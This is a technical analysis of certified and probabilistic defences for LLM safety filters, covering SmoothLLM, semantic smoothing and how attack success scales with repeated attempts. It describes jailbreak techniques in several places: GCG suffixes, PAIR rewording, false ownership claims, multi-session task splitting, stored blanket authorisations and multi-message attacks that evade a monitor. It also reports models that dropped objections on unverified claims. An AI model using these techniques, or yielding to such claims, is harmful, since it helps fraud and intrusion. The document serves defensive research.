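With $\rho = 0.01$, the filter must be right for at least 99% of the perturbations drawn from that distribution. The left-hand side of the inequality is the same average over noise as in a smoothed guarantee. Researchers usually score a filter by counting the test inputs for which the inequality holds.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, aimed to train image classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all. The standard alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on the worst perturbation that a search can find for each image. This makes classifiers harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. Robey and colleagues attributed much of the lost accuracy to a few rare perturbations, and wanted a classifier that did not have to withstand them.

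### Training on the worst few percent

A training algorithm needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier gets more wrong. The direct way to ignore a share $\rho$ of perturbations would be to minimise the loss that only that share exceeds. This quantity is hard to minimise, so Robey and colleagues used a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of cases. With 100 random perturbations and $\rho = 0.05$, it is the average of the five largest losses. For a loss $\ell$ it equals

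$$\min_{t}\; \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(\ell(\delta) - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $t$ is the value that the loss exceeds on a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations. In each step, the algorithm draws random perturbations of an image, adjusts $t$, and then updates the network to reduce the losses above $t$. The formula gives the average loss at $\rho = 1$ and approaches the maximum loss as $\rho$ falls to 0.

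Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had already proposed another family that runs from the mean to the maximum:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\delta[\,\ell(\delta)^q\,]\big)^{1/q}.$$

Suppose the loss is 1 for 1% of perturbations and 0 for the rest. The result is 0.01 for $q = 1$, 0.1 for $q = 2$, 0.63 for $q = 10$ and 0.95 for $q = 100$, so larger values of $q$ give the rare failures more weight. Robey and colleagues objected that these averages are hard to compute during training, and that the value of $q$ doesn't indicate what the trained classifier will withstand. The second objection seems right, because $q = 10$ has no plain meaning the way a tolerance of 1% does.

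### Less to learn, and less protection

Robey and colleagues proved that their goal can be met with almost no loss of accuracy. Their example has two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation, its error exceeds the best possible ordinary error by an amount that does not shrink as $d$ grows. If it may fail on a fixed share $\rho > 0$ of the perturbations, however small, the excess falls to zero like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

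Random perturbations in many dimensions hardly move an input in any one direction, so a classifier can withstand most of them with little loss of accuracy. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has $d = 3{,}072$ values, 99% of random perturbations move the input towards the boundary between the classes by less than about 4% of $r$. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can move the input towards it by the full $r$, about 24 times as far.

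Their result on the number of training examples is narrower, since it shows that the relaxation helps for some specially built problems but not that it helps in general. For any small $\rho_0$, they constructed a set of rules for which worst-case learning needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples, while learning with a tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ needs only a constant number. For $\rho_0$ of one in a million, the logarithm is about 20.

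Relaxing the guarantee from all perturbations to most doesn't always help. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for every $\rho$, the fraction of perturbations allowed to fail, there is a class of rules that no proper learner can learn. A proper learner is an algorithm that must return a rule from the class. The class has VC dimension at most 1, no higher than that of thresholds on a line. Yet for any such algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a case where the algorithm has at least a one in seven chance of picking a rule that fails on more than an eighth of inputs, even though some rule in the class fails on none.

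The construction exploits the sharp cutoff at $\rho$. Around each of many chosen inputs, every rule is wrong on a share $\rho$ of the perturbations, the most allowed. Each rule is also wrong on a few small extra sets of perturbations, which push it over the limit at some inputs but not others. These sets are chosen so that, for any pattern of passes and failures across the inputs, some rule produces it, even though the rules differ very little.

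A gradual penalty removes this difficulty. If a rule's loss rises in proportion to the share of perturbations it gets wrong, reaching 1 at $\rho$, an algorithm can learn any class of finite VC dimension by choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. Raman and colleagues also showed that the sharp cutoff is learnable if the algorithm only has to match the best rule at a slightly stricter tolerance $\rho^* < \rho$. The number of examples then grows like

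$$\frac{d}{(\rho - \rho^*)^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is now the VC dimension and $\epsilon$ the permitted excess error. For a linear probe with $d = 5{,}001$, $\rho = 1\%$, $\rho^* = 0.5\%$ and $\epsilon = 5\%$, this comes to 80 billion examples, leaving out constants and a logarithm, so it is no practical guide to training one.

In another of their theorems, $\rho^* = 0$ and the algorithm minimises worst-case errors on the training data. The resulting rule is probabilistically robust for any distribution of perturbations within the set, with nearly the same failure rate as the best worst-case rule in the class. Adversarial training approximates this minimisation, so it should also give some probabilistic robustness, and in practice it does.

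### An attacker looks for the excluded share

On the small images of CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. They compared random changes of this size with changes found by a search:

| Training method | Correct on clean images | Correct for at least 99% of random changes | Correct after a search for a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
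| Rice and colleagues | 85.1% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial (best of five versions) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method clearly won by the paper's own measure and kept nearly all of the accuracy on clean images. But the search found a harmful change for at least 99% of the images that had passed the test for random changes. On photographs of house numbers, 91.7% of images passed the random test and 3.1% withstood the search. On handwritten digits, the new method scored 98.5% on the random test and 26.0% against the search, while a standard form of adversarial training scored 98.3% and 94.5%.

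A tolerance of 1% limits only an attacker who draws one perturbation at random. At that tolerance, the transfer bound guarantees nothing once the concentration factor reaches 100, and an attacker who keeps the best of 100 random perturbations can succeed up to 63% of the time. A search that follows the network's gradients does far better. Rare failures may be acceptable when the perturbations come from dirt on a camera lens, but an attacker will search for them in a safety filter.

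Later work has also weakened the case for the method. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness, found that adversarial training usually beats the methods designed for this goal on both random and worst-case perturbations, with little or no extra computation. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that it was difficult to keep worst-case robustness competitive when training on tail risk. It proposes training on likely failures found by a randomised search.

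### SmoothLLM and its vote over misspelled prompts

A guarantee against most perturbations is much more useful if the defender draws the perturbations after the attacker has committed to an input. Suppose 1% of the perturbed copies of a harmful prompt get through. If the filter accepts the prompt only when at least six of ten copies get through, it fails about once in five billion tries. But this assumes the 1% rate holds for the prompt the attacker sends, which the attacker chooses.

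Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used such a vote against jailbreaks. Their main target was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that appends a string of mostly meaningless characters to a harmful request. They noticed that these suffixes are fragile, since changing a tenth of the characters could cut the success rate to below 1%. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each one at random.
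2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Use a separate judge to decide which answers are jailbreaks.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

The defence therefore combines an output filter with random changes to the prompt. Without it, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2, both open models. With more than six copies of the prompt and random replacement of characters, the success rate fell below 1% for both. Even two copies reduced it to 14% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2.

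The defence worked less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. The defence halved PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate against GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. It also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77% to 72% for Vicuna and from 77% to 70% for Llama 2. The model must answer every copy in full, so using 20 copies takes about 20 times as much computation.

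### The "k-unstable" assumption

To calculate how well the vote should work, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is $k$-unstable. This means that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds if fewer do. The rest is counting. Let the prompt have $L$ characters, of which $S$ belong to the suffix, and let the defence pick $R$ positions at random. The number $X$ of picked positions in the suffix has a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn:

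$$\Pr[X = i] = \frac{\binom{S}{i}\binom{L - S}{R - i}}{\binom{L}{R}}.$$

(In this notation, the formula printed in *SmoothLLM* has $\binom{R}{i}$ in place of $\binom{S}{i}$. This must be a slip, because the probabilities would then not add up to 1.)

Let $p_{\text{safe}}$ be the probability that a perturbed copy does not produce a jailbreak. Under the assumption, this is the probability that at least $k$ suffix characters really change, allowing for the occasional replacement by the same character. The copies are independent, so the chance that the vote stops the attack follows a binomial distribution:

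$$\Pr[\text{attack fails}] = \sum_{t = \lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{t}\, p_{\text{safe}}^{\,t}\,(1 - p_{\text{safe}})^{n-t}.$$

A tie counts as a success for the defence, because the rule returns a jailbreak only if more than half of the answers are jailbreaks.

The guarantee that Robey and colleagues call a certificate rests on an assumption about the attack, and it doesn't cover attacks that don't satisfy that assumption. The certificates for images and tokens are instead based on measurements on the input in question, and they hold for any attack within the budget. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested the defence on jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play. It gave no consistent protection, because a few misspellings don't change what such a prompt means.

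### Success that decays instead of stopping

The assumption isn't accurate even for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, generated GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful prompts and measured how often they still worked after $i$ characters had changed. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It followed a curve of the form

$$\text{success}(i) \approx a\,e^{-b i} + c.$$

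For GCG against Llama 2 with random replacements, the fit was $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the decay by assuming that an attack depends on a few critical characters and that each change has the same independent chance of hitting one. With $b = 0.376$, that chance is about 31%. PAIR's success rate generally decayed more slowly and levelled off at a higher value.

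They therefore replaced the sharp cutoff with a probability. A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if, when at least $k$ of its characters change, the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

$$p_{\text{safe}} \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k],$$

and the binomial formula stays the same. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives back essentially the old assumption.

Their worked case is an organisation that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. It accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the fitted curve falls below 5% at 5.49 changes, so $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence picks 24 positions. On average, ten of these fall in the suffix, and at least six do so with probability 97.8%. Therefore

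$$p_{\text{safe}} \ge 0.95 \times 0.978 = 0.929.$$

Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies. Their formula gives a 99.998% probability that the attack then fails, far above the target. Two copies would give 99.5%, because the attack would succeed only if both produced jailbreaks. One copy gives 92.9%, just below the target.

### An average that voting cannot improve

These figures are too optimistic because the argument uses $\varepsilon$ in two senses. The definition uses the share of random changes that a single suffix survives, but the estimate comes from a curve averaged over many suffixes. The binomial formula needs the share for a single suffix, which can differ greatly from the average.

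If every suffix survives 5% of the large perturbations, then each of the ten copies of a prompt independently has a 5% chance of producing a jailbreak, and the formula is right. Suppose instead that 5% of the suffixes survive every perturbation and the rest survive none of the large ones. The average success rate is still 5%, but when an attacker sends a suffix that survives every perturbation, every copy produces a jailbreak, so the defence fails against 5% of the attacks however many copies vote.

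| What is true of the suffixes | Failure rate with 10 copies | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| All are $k$-unstable with $k = 6$ | 1 in 24 million | practically 0 |
| Each survives 5% of large perturbations | 1 in 48,000 | practically 0 |
| 5% survive everything, the rest no large perturbation | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Worst case with the same average | 8.7% | about 12% |

The last row assumes only that 7.1% of copies (1 − 0.929) produce jailbreaks on average. With ten copies, in the worst case, about one suffix in ten survives about three quarters of its perturbations, and the defence stops 91.3% of attacks, which is below the 95% target. Adding copies makes the worst case worse, because a suffix that survives slightly more than half of its perturbations wins a large vote almost every time. As the number of copies grows, the share of attacks that succeed in the worst case approaches 14.2%,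 twice the average share of copies that produce jailbreaks.

We need data to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth, and the fitted curve is some evidence that the suffixes differ. If each change had an independent chance of breaking any attack, the success rate would decay to zero, but it levels off at 1.3%. Some suffixes may be nearly immune to misspelling, or the model may sometimes answer the harmful request whatever follows it. The judge could also account for part of the 1.3%. Robey and colleagues found that when they garbled prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks.

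The estimate is conservative in one respect, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra read $\varepsilon$ off the curve at six changes. A typical copy has ten changes in the suffix, where the curve gives only 2%. If the 1.3% floor consists of suffixes that survive every perturbation, the defence would still stop almost 99% of the attacks and meet its target, but its failure rate would be about 600 times what the formula gives.

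The other end of the curve is more worrying because it gives a success rate of 30% at zero changes, although an unaltered suffix that works should succeed every time. Either the exponential form breaks down near zero, or about 70% of the suffixes in the average never worked. If they never worked, the success rate among working suffixes would be more than three times as high as the curve, or 14% at six changes, and it would take 13 changes to bring it down to 5%. Only about 14% of copies have that many changes in the suffix, so the lower bound on $p_{\text{safe}}$ would be 0.13 and the vote would have no useful guarantee.

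A developer could settle this by testing a hundred perturbed copies of each suffix and reporting how many suffixes still work in more than half of their copies. That would still be an average-case result for suffixes drawn from one attack program. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same test and send only the suffixes that pass, just as an attacker of an image classifier looks for the perturbations that the guarantee excludes.

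Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who cannot see the random draws or adjust the suffix during a vote. Both conditions are reasonable, but the attacker could still prepare more robust suffixes in advance, and the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ would then no longer apply. Robey and colleagues tried to optimise suffixes against a simplified version of their defence, and these were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues put little trust in their own search's failures against randomised defences.

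Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and they note that the fitted values may not carry over to other models or attacks. They also acknowledge assuming that the effects of separate character changes are roughly independent, which may be false for attacks that exploit particular linguistic structures. They advise anyone who deploys the defence to refit the curve for the expected attack, but an attacker can use a different one.

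## How closely the perturbation models match real attacks

Guarantees for safety filters all limit the attacker. Depending on the guarantee, the attacker may change pixels slightly, add a short suffix, replace a few tokens, use a suffix that stops working after a few misspellings, or draw inputs from a distribution that is not too concentrated relative to a base distribution. A guarantee's protection depends on how many real attacks stay within its limit. Checking this requires measuring the distance between the plain request and the attack, and the available measures for text count symbol changes.

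### What a distance between texts measures

"How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" and "What cooking time gives a boiled egg with a runny centre?" mean the same thing, but turning the first question into the second takes at least 11 changes to its 13 words (nine replacements and two deletions). Replacing "soft" with "hard" takes one change and calls for a different answer. So any budget of word changes large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the question about a hard yolk.

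The certificates for prompts covered about two replaced tokens on average. Even if every word were one token and all 11 changes were replacements, masking a quarter of the tokens would hide every changed token in only one of 4.2 million copies. That is far below the threshold of one in 22,000 that those certificates use.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that edit distance doesn't capture meaning, so researchers have to rely on human raters or other models. Length is another obstacle. Shen, Chen and colleagues report in *Do Anything Now* (2023) that jailbreak prompts shared online in 2023 averaged 555 tokens.

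The changes that guarantees assume all have a defined distance, but ordinary changes can easily exceed the budgets:

| Assumed change | Distance | Budget in typical results | An ordinary change, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | ℓ2 norm | 1 to 4 | Brightening a photograph by a tenth: 39 |
| Suffix that misspellings break | Changed characters | Breaks after about 6 | Fluent role-play: usually survives |
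| Short suffix | Added tokens | Up to 20 | Shared jailbreak prompt: 555 on average |
| Replaced tokens | Replaced tokens | About 2 | The egg paraphrase: 11 |
| Bounded density ratio | Concentration factor $C$ | Useful up to $1/p$ | Copying a prompt that works: at least $1/p$ |

In the last row, $p$ is the filter's miss probability on the base distribution. For the changes that attackers commonly make, the distance is either a poor guide to meaning or missing altogether:

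| Attacker's change | Distance | How far a typical attack moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Changed words, which ignores meaning | Most of the words |
| Translation | Changed words, which ignores meaning | Nearly all of the words |
| False claim of permission | Added words | Often one short sentence |
| Splitting a task over several messages | None in these guarantees | Undefined, and each message may look ordinary |

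### What recovered prompt logs show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published a study of how people use AI models to hack, commit fraud and find software flaws. The study drew on prompt logs that applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computers that run them. The hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

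Talos found no sophisticated encoding. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target, which the models often accepted without checking. Other users called the work a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a programme that pays for reports of flaws). Some split a task over several sessions and files, or saved a blanket authorization in the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later session.

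One operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the messages were close to phishing, but dropped its objection based only on the operator's claim that the recipients were former users of their own site. The project's files contradicted that claim. In another case, a toolkit called Hephaestus divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents and described the steps in neutral words. No agent had the whole objective, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

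Models refused in some of the logs. One declined to attack a live website without written authorization, but in other sessions with the same operator it accepted a short statement such as "my own server". Another resisted only after it had built the basic attack tool. A third refused outright, and the operator switched to a model without safeguards.

These logs are good evidence that simple methods worked in real operations and across several products. They don't show how often the methods worked, because Talos reports case studies without overall rates. The people in the sample had also carelessly exposed their own files, and more careful attackers may use different techniques. Even if ten attackers were chosen at random and none used encoding, up to 26% of all attackers could still use it, at 95% confidence. Talos could not always tell whether a user was a criminal or a legitimate tester,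 and its term "guardrails" does not separate a model's trained refusals from a filter's decisions.

Nearly all the cases also involve computer crime and fraud. Simple claims may not be enough to get past stricter filters. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers had to split questions into fragments and disguise the names of chemicals. The people in the Talos logs may therefore have used no encoding only because they didn't need it.

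### Prompts that people shared online

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks relied on deception, invented settings and claims of special privileges, often in combination. *Don't Listen To Me*, a 2024 study of 448 jailbreak prompts found online, lists similar patterns, including pretending the request is for research and asking for an answer in another language. Both collections contain prompts that people chose to publish, which may differ from those they use privately, and both predate current models.

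Shen and colleagues also found that a November 2023 version of ChatGPT reduced the success rate of 71% of the prompts to below 10%. When they then reworded the most effective prompts, changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 48% to 52%, changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. 5% of an average-length prompt is about 28 tokens, which is 14 times a certified budget of two tokens.

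Pratap and colleagues tested defences on 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, without adapting the prompts to the defences. Four of their six open models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so nearly all the successful attacks were on the other two. Erase-and-check looks for a harmful request by removing text from the end of a prompt, but here the whole prompt carried the attack, so there was no suffix to remove. The defence left the average attack success rate at 13% whether it could erase a tenth of the prompt or half of it.

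Splitting the task across several messages was far more effective. DeepSeek-r1 had refused every single-message attack, but 76% of attacks spread over four messages succeeded. Across all six models, 42% of these attacks succeeded, even with a monitor that checked the conversation after each message. The monitor flagged 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the conversations where no attack succeeded. The single-message and multi-message tests used different attacks, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but a model that refuses every single-message attack can still fail in a longer conversation.

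### Noise that matches the transformation

Randomising what the attacker changes can make a perturbation model more realistic. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) did this for images in *TSS*. Rotating or brightening a photograph changes almost every pixel, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is large, but the transformation has only one parameter. They reported that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74% to 22%.

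To protect against brightening, the defender adds the same random amount to every pixel of a copy, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. If an attacker has already brightened the image by $b$ and the defender adds $z$, the total is $b + z$. The attack only moves the centre of the noise, so the usual calculation applies to this one number. With a noise level of 0.1 and 99% of the copies blocked, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to

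$$0.1 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 0.23.$$

For an ImageNet image, a change of that size has an ℓ2 norm of about 90, nearly 80 times the radius of 1.16 that ordinary pixel noise gave in the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.5$. But the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes nothing except the brightness.

Rotation is harder because a computer has to estimate pixel values between the original ones, so turning an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30. Li and colleagues certify many sampled angles with ordinary pixel noise, then prove that every angle in between produces an image within the certified radius of a sampled one. This gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

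The method depends on describing the attack with a few numbers. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, says image transformations can be certified, although they change so many pixels, because they can be described this way. Nobody has a similar description of all the ways to reword a request. A developer could check every result, without needing noise, if attackers could only run a prompt through one of 20 fixed translation programs, but they can also edit the translation afterwards.

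### Paraphrases as noise

A language model can supply random changes that resemble rewording. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) have a model rewrite each prompt several times, answer every version and follow the majority. The rewrites include summaries, paraphrases, translations and spelling corrections, and a small trained network chooses among these types of rewrite for each prompt. Summaries help against attacks framed as fiction because they may drop the story.

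On Vicuna, the defence reduced the success rate of automatically generated suffixes from 100% to 2%. It reduced the success rates of two attacks that produce readable text from 100% to 20% and 26%. Those attacks had targeted the undefended model. When Ji and colleagues ran the two attacks directly against the defended system, the success rates were 34% and 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without the defence. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell only from 46.8% to 44.2%.

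Pratap and colleagues had less encouraging results. In their test on public prompts, attacks had an average success rate of 16.0% with semantic smoothing and 13.3% with no defence. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. A faithful paraphrase will keep the false story if it is part of what the prompt means.

Ji and colleagues don't offer a certificate, and the reason is in the mathematics. Let $P_x$ be the distribution of rewrites of a prompt $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that a filter flags a rewrite. For any other prompt $x'$,

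$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - \mathrm{TV}(P_x, P_{x'}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. To calculate it, one needs the likelihood ratio $P_{x'}(z)/P_x(z)$ for the possible rewrites $z$.

With masking, the distance for $m$ replaced tokens is $1 - \beta^m$, where $\beta$ is the probability of masking a token. The inequality then becomes the masking certificate of Chen and colleagues. The distance depends only on $m$, so the developer knows it in advance for every attack of that size.

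Nobody has such a formula for paraphrases. Suppose the filter flags 95% of the rewrites of a plain harmful request. If the distribution of rewrites of the attacker's version is at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the distribution for the plain request, the filter still flags at least 65% of the new rewrites. If the distance is 0.95 or more, the guaranteed rate is zero. Without the ratio, the developer can't tell which case applies.

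A developer who runs the rewriting model can calculate the ratio for one known $x'$, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write. But if the developer knows $x'$, running the filter on it is easier. A certificate needs the largest distance over all the prompts an attacker might write, and that distance can be 1, for example if the prompt contains an instruction that the rewriting model follows.

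The problem would disappear if the model turned every wording of a request into the same standard sentence. The distance between any two wordings of that request would then be 0, and the guarantee would apply in full to all of them. But proving that a model does this for all wordings would require a formal definition of "the same meaning", which nobody has.

Newer certificates with similar names cover fewer kinds of attack than the names suggest. The "Certified Semantic Smoothing" in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) covers attacks that replace a limited number of tokens, and it assumes that the attacker leaves certain structural tokens unchanged. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with similar ones, but it is designed for attacks that change only a few words.

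### When a small change should alter the decision

A certificate is desirable only if the same decision is right for every input it covers. If a harmless request lies within the certified distance of a harmful one, the certificate guarantees a false alarm on the harmless request. For the short prompts that Chen and colleagues tested, certified budgets of about two tokens were already nearly large enough for this to happen.

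Choosing a better budget doesn't solve the problem. For the egg question, the paraphrase that should get the same answer is 11 changes away, but the question about a hard yolk, which should get a different answer, is only one change away. The same problem arises when a filter has to handle "How do I get into my house without a key?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?"

A stable filter may give similar prompts the same decision even when the decisions should differ. Developers can test for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a training set with many such prompts, including ones with double meanings, figurative language and harmless targets. "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is a typical prompt with a double meaning. A filter that blocks these prompts may have this problem.

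Claims of permission are a harder version of the label problem. A claim such as "I own this server" is only a few tokens long, so an attacker can add it to the end of a request without exceeding the suffix budget of erase-and-check. If the filter flags the request without the claim, the guarantee works as intended and the request is still flagged with the claim, even when the user really does own the server. If the filter allows the request without the claim, because testing a server is often legitimate, the guarantee doesn't apply, since it covers only requests that the filter flags on their own.

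A filter that sees only the text cannot distinguish honest users from liars who send the same request, no matter how much it improves. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request with the same claim, and 50 of them are lying. Allowing the request means 50 misses, and blocking it means 950 false alarms. Avoiding this requires evidence from outside the prompt, such as proof that the user controls the server. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they also have to serve security professionals.

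### The case for narrow certificates and the case against

A narrow certificate has a clear advantage over an untested defence because no later attack within its budget can prove it wrong. Automated attacks need little skill and can run against many requests, so blocking even one family of them could be useful. Schwinn and colleagues argue more generally that research on language models needs smaller problems with measurable goals. They point out that most older trial-and-error defences failed under later testing, and that an attacker without limits can usually get past any defence. On this view, an unrealistic budget is acceptable as a first step.

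The objection is that attackers choose the easiest method available. Someone who can succeed by claiming to own a server has no reason to search for a meaningless suffix. If 5% of attacks fall within a certificate's budget, even a perfect certificate stops at most 5% of them, and fewer once those attackers switch methods. The defence may also do harm. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, a vote over misspelled copies raised the attack success rate against one model, Phi-4, from 24% to 38%. They made 30 such comparisons, so the increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure harm as well as benefit.

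The objection seems stronger for computer crime on present evidence, because the attacks Talos recovered would have got around these certificates with almost no extra effort. The case for a narrow certificate is better where a system already stops the easy methods, since attackers then have to use more elaborate ones. Either way, a certified budget means little to a reader who doesn't know what share of recorded attacks falls within it.

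### Records that could test an assumption

To measure that share, a developer needs pairs of plain requests and the versions attackers sent. Large public collections usually lack these pairs. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, a dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 harmless ones. It labels each prompt with its source and tactic but has no field for the original request, and some of its prompts come from attack methods rather than from users. It can show which tactics researchers have studied, but not how much real attackers change their requests.

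If a developer with suitable pairs examines 300 randomly chosen attacks and finds that all of them fall within the budget, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of attacks from the same source fall outside it. The sample should include failed attempts, because successful attacks alone show only which methods beat the old filter. It should also keep whole conversations together, because otherwise a task split across several messages will look like a series of ordinary messages. A second set of pairs, in which a small edit changes the correct decision, would show how large the budget can be before it forces false alarms.

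Pratap and colleagues propose a check that developers could run before deployment. The developer first writes down the defence's assumption and calculates whether the planned number of votes could support a guarantee. The developer then measures whether the defence makes any model less safe, and tries at least one attack spread over several messages. For algorithms, Bach and colleagues instead recommend starting with observations and basing the assumptions on them.

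Attackers will respond to a new filter, so a measurement taken before deployment soon goes out of date. Guarantees that cover a range of input distributions have the same weakness. Weber bounds a model's average loss over every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, using only the model's outputs, but someone still has to show that the distribution of attackers' inputs stays within that distance.

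After deployment, the most useful records would be dated sequences of attempts from the same account, including those the filter allowed. These would show how many words attackers change after a refusal and when they abandon rewording for another method. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had refined jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, so part of this history is public. For the rest, developers would have to review a random sample of allowed traffic and pay red-teamers who know the certificate to look for the easiest way around it.

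## Repeated attempts, rare failures and the cost of an attack

An attacker who gets a refusal can usually try again. If each of $T$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
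| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When $pT$ is well below 1, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is close to $pT$, so ten times as many attempts cancel out a tenfold improvement in the filter. If $p$ is 0.1% and the developer wants to keep the chance of a success across the whole campaign below 5%, it can allow the attacker at most 51 attempts.

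### Uneven prompts and attackers who learn

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some targets are much easier than others. When red-teamers attacked Anthropic's first prototype classifiers, more than 30 of their reports contained a successful answer to the easiest of ten forbidden questions, and only four contained a successful answer to the hardest, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*.

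The success rates of individual prompts can be uneven too. In each row below, a randomly chosen prompt works 1% of the time on average:

| How success is spread over prompts | 100 random prompts, once each | One random prompt, 100 times | Next try with a prompt that just worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| 2% of prompts work half the time, the rest never | 63% | 2% | 50% |
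| 1% of prompts always work, the rest never | 63% | 1% | 100% |

An attacker who tries 100 different prompts has the same chance of success in all three cases, but in the last two a success also gives them a prompt worth reusing. In general, a prompt that has worked once will work again with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$, which the average success rate alone doesn't determine.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. Let $p_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds, given that the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success is $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$. If $p_t$ stays at 0.01%, 100 attempts give the attacker a 1% chance. If the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise $p_t$ by 0.01 percentage points, 100 attempts give a 40% chance. A developer who has measured only $p_1$ can't tell these attackers apart. A smoothed guarantee would limit both, because no $p_t$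 could exceed $\varepsilon$.

### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

A developer who tests 1,000 harmful prompts and sees no failure can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate $p$ is below about 0.3%. At $p = 0.3\%$, another 1,000 prompts would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test of this size. A prompt that failed once may succeed on another try, so they measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, or elicitation probability, $p(x)$. If users send $n$ prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$. Often a few prompts with large $p(x)$ account for most of this chance, so the method extrapolates the largest values.

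It first converts each probability to a score, $\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$, which is higher for riskier prompts. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts above a high score often falls exponentially:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

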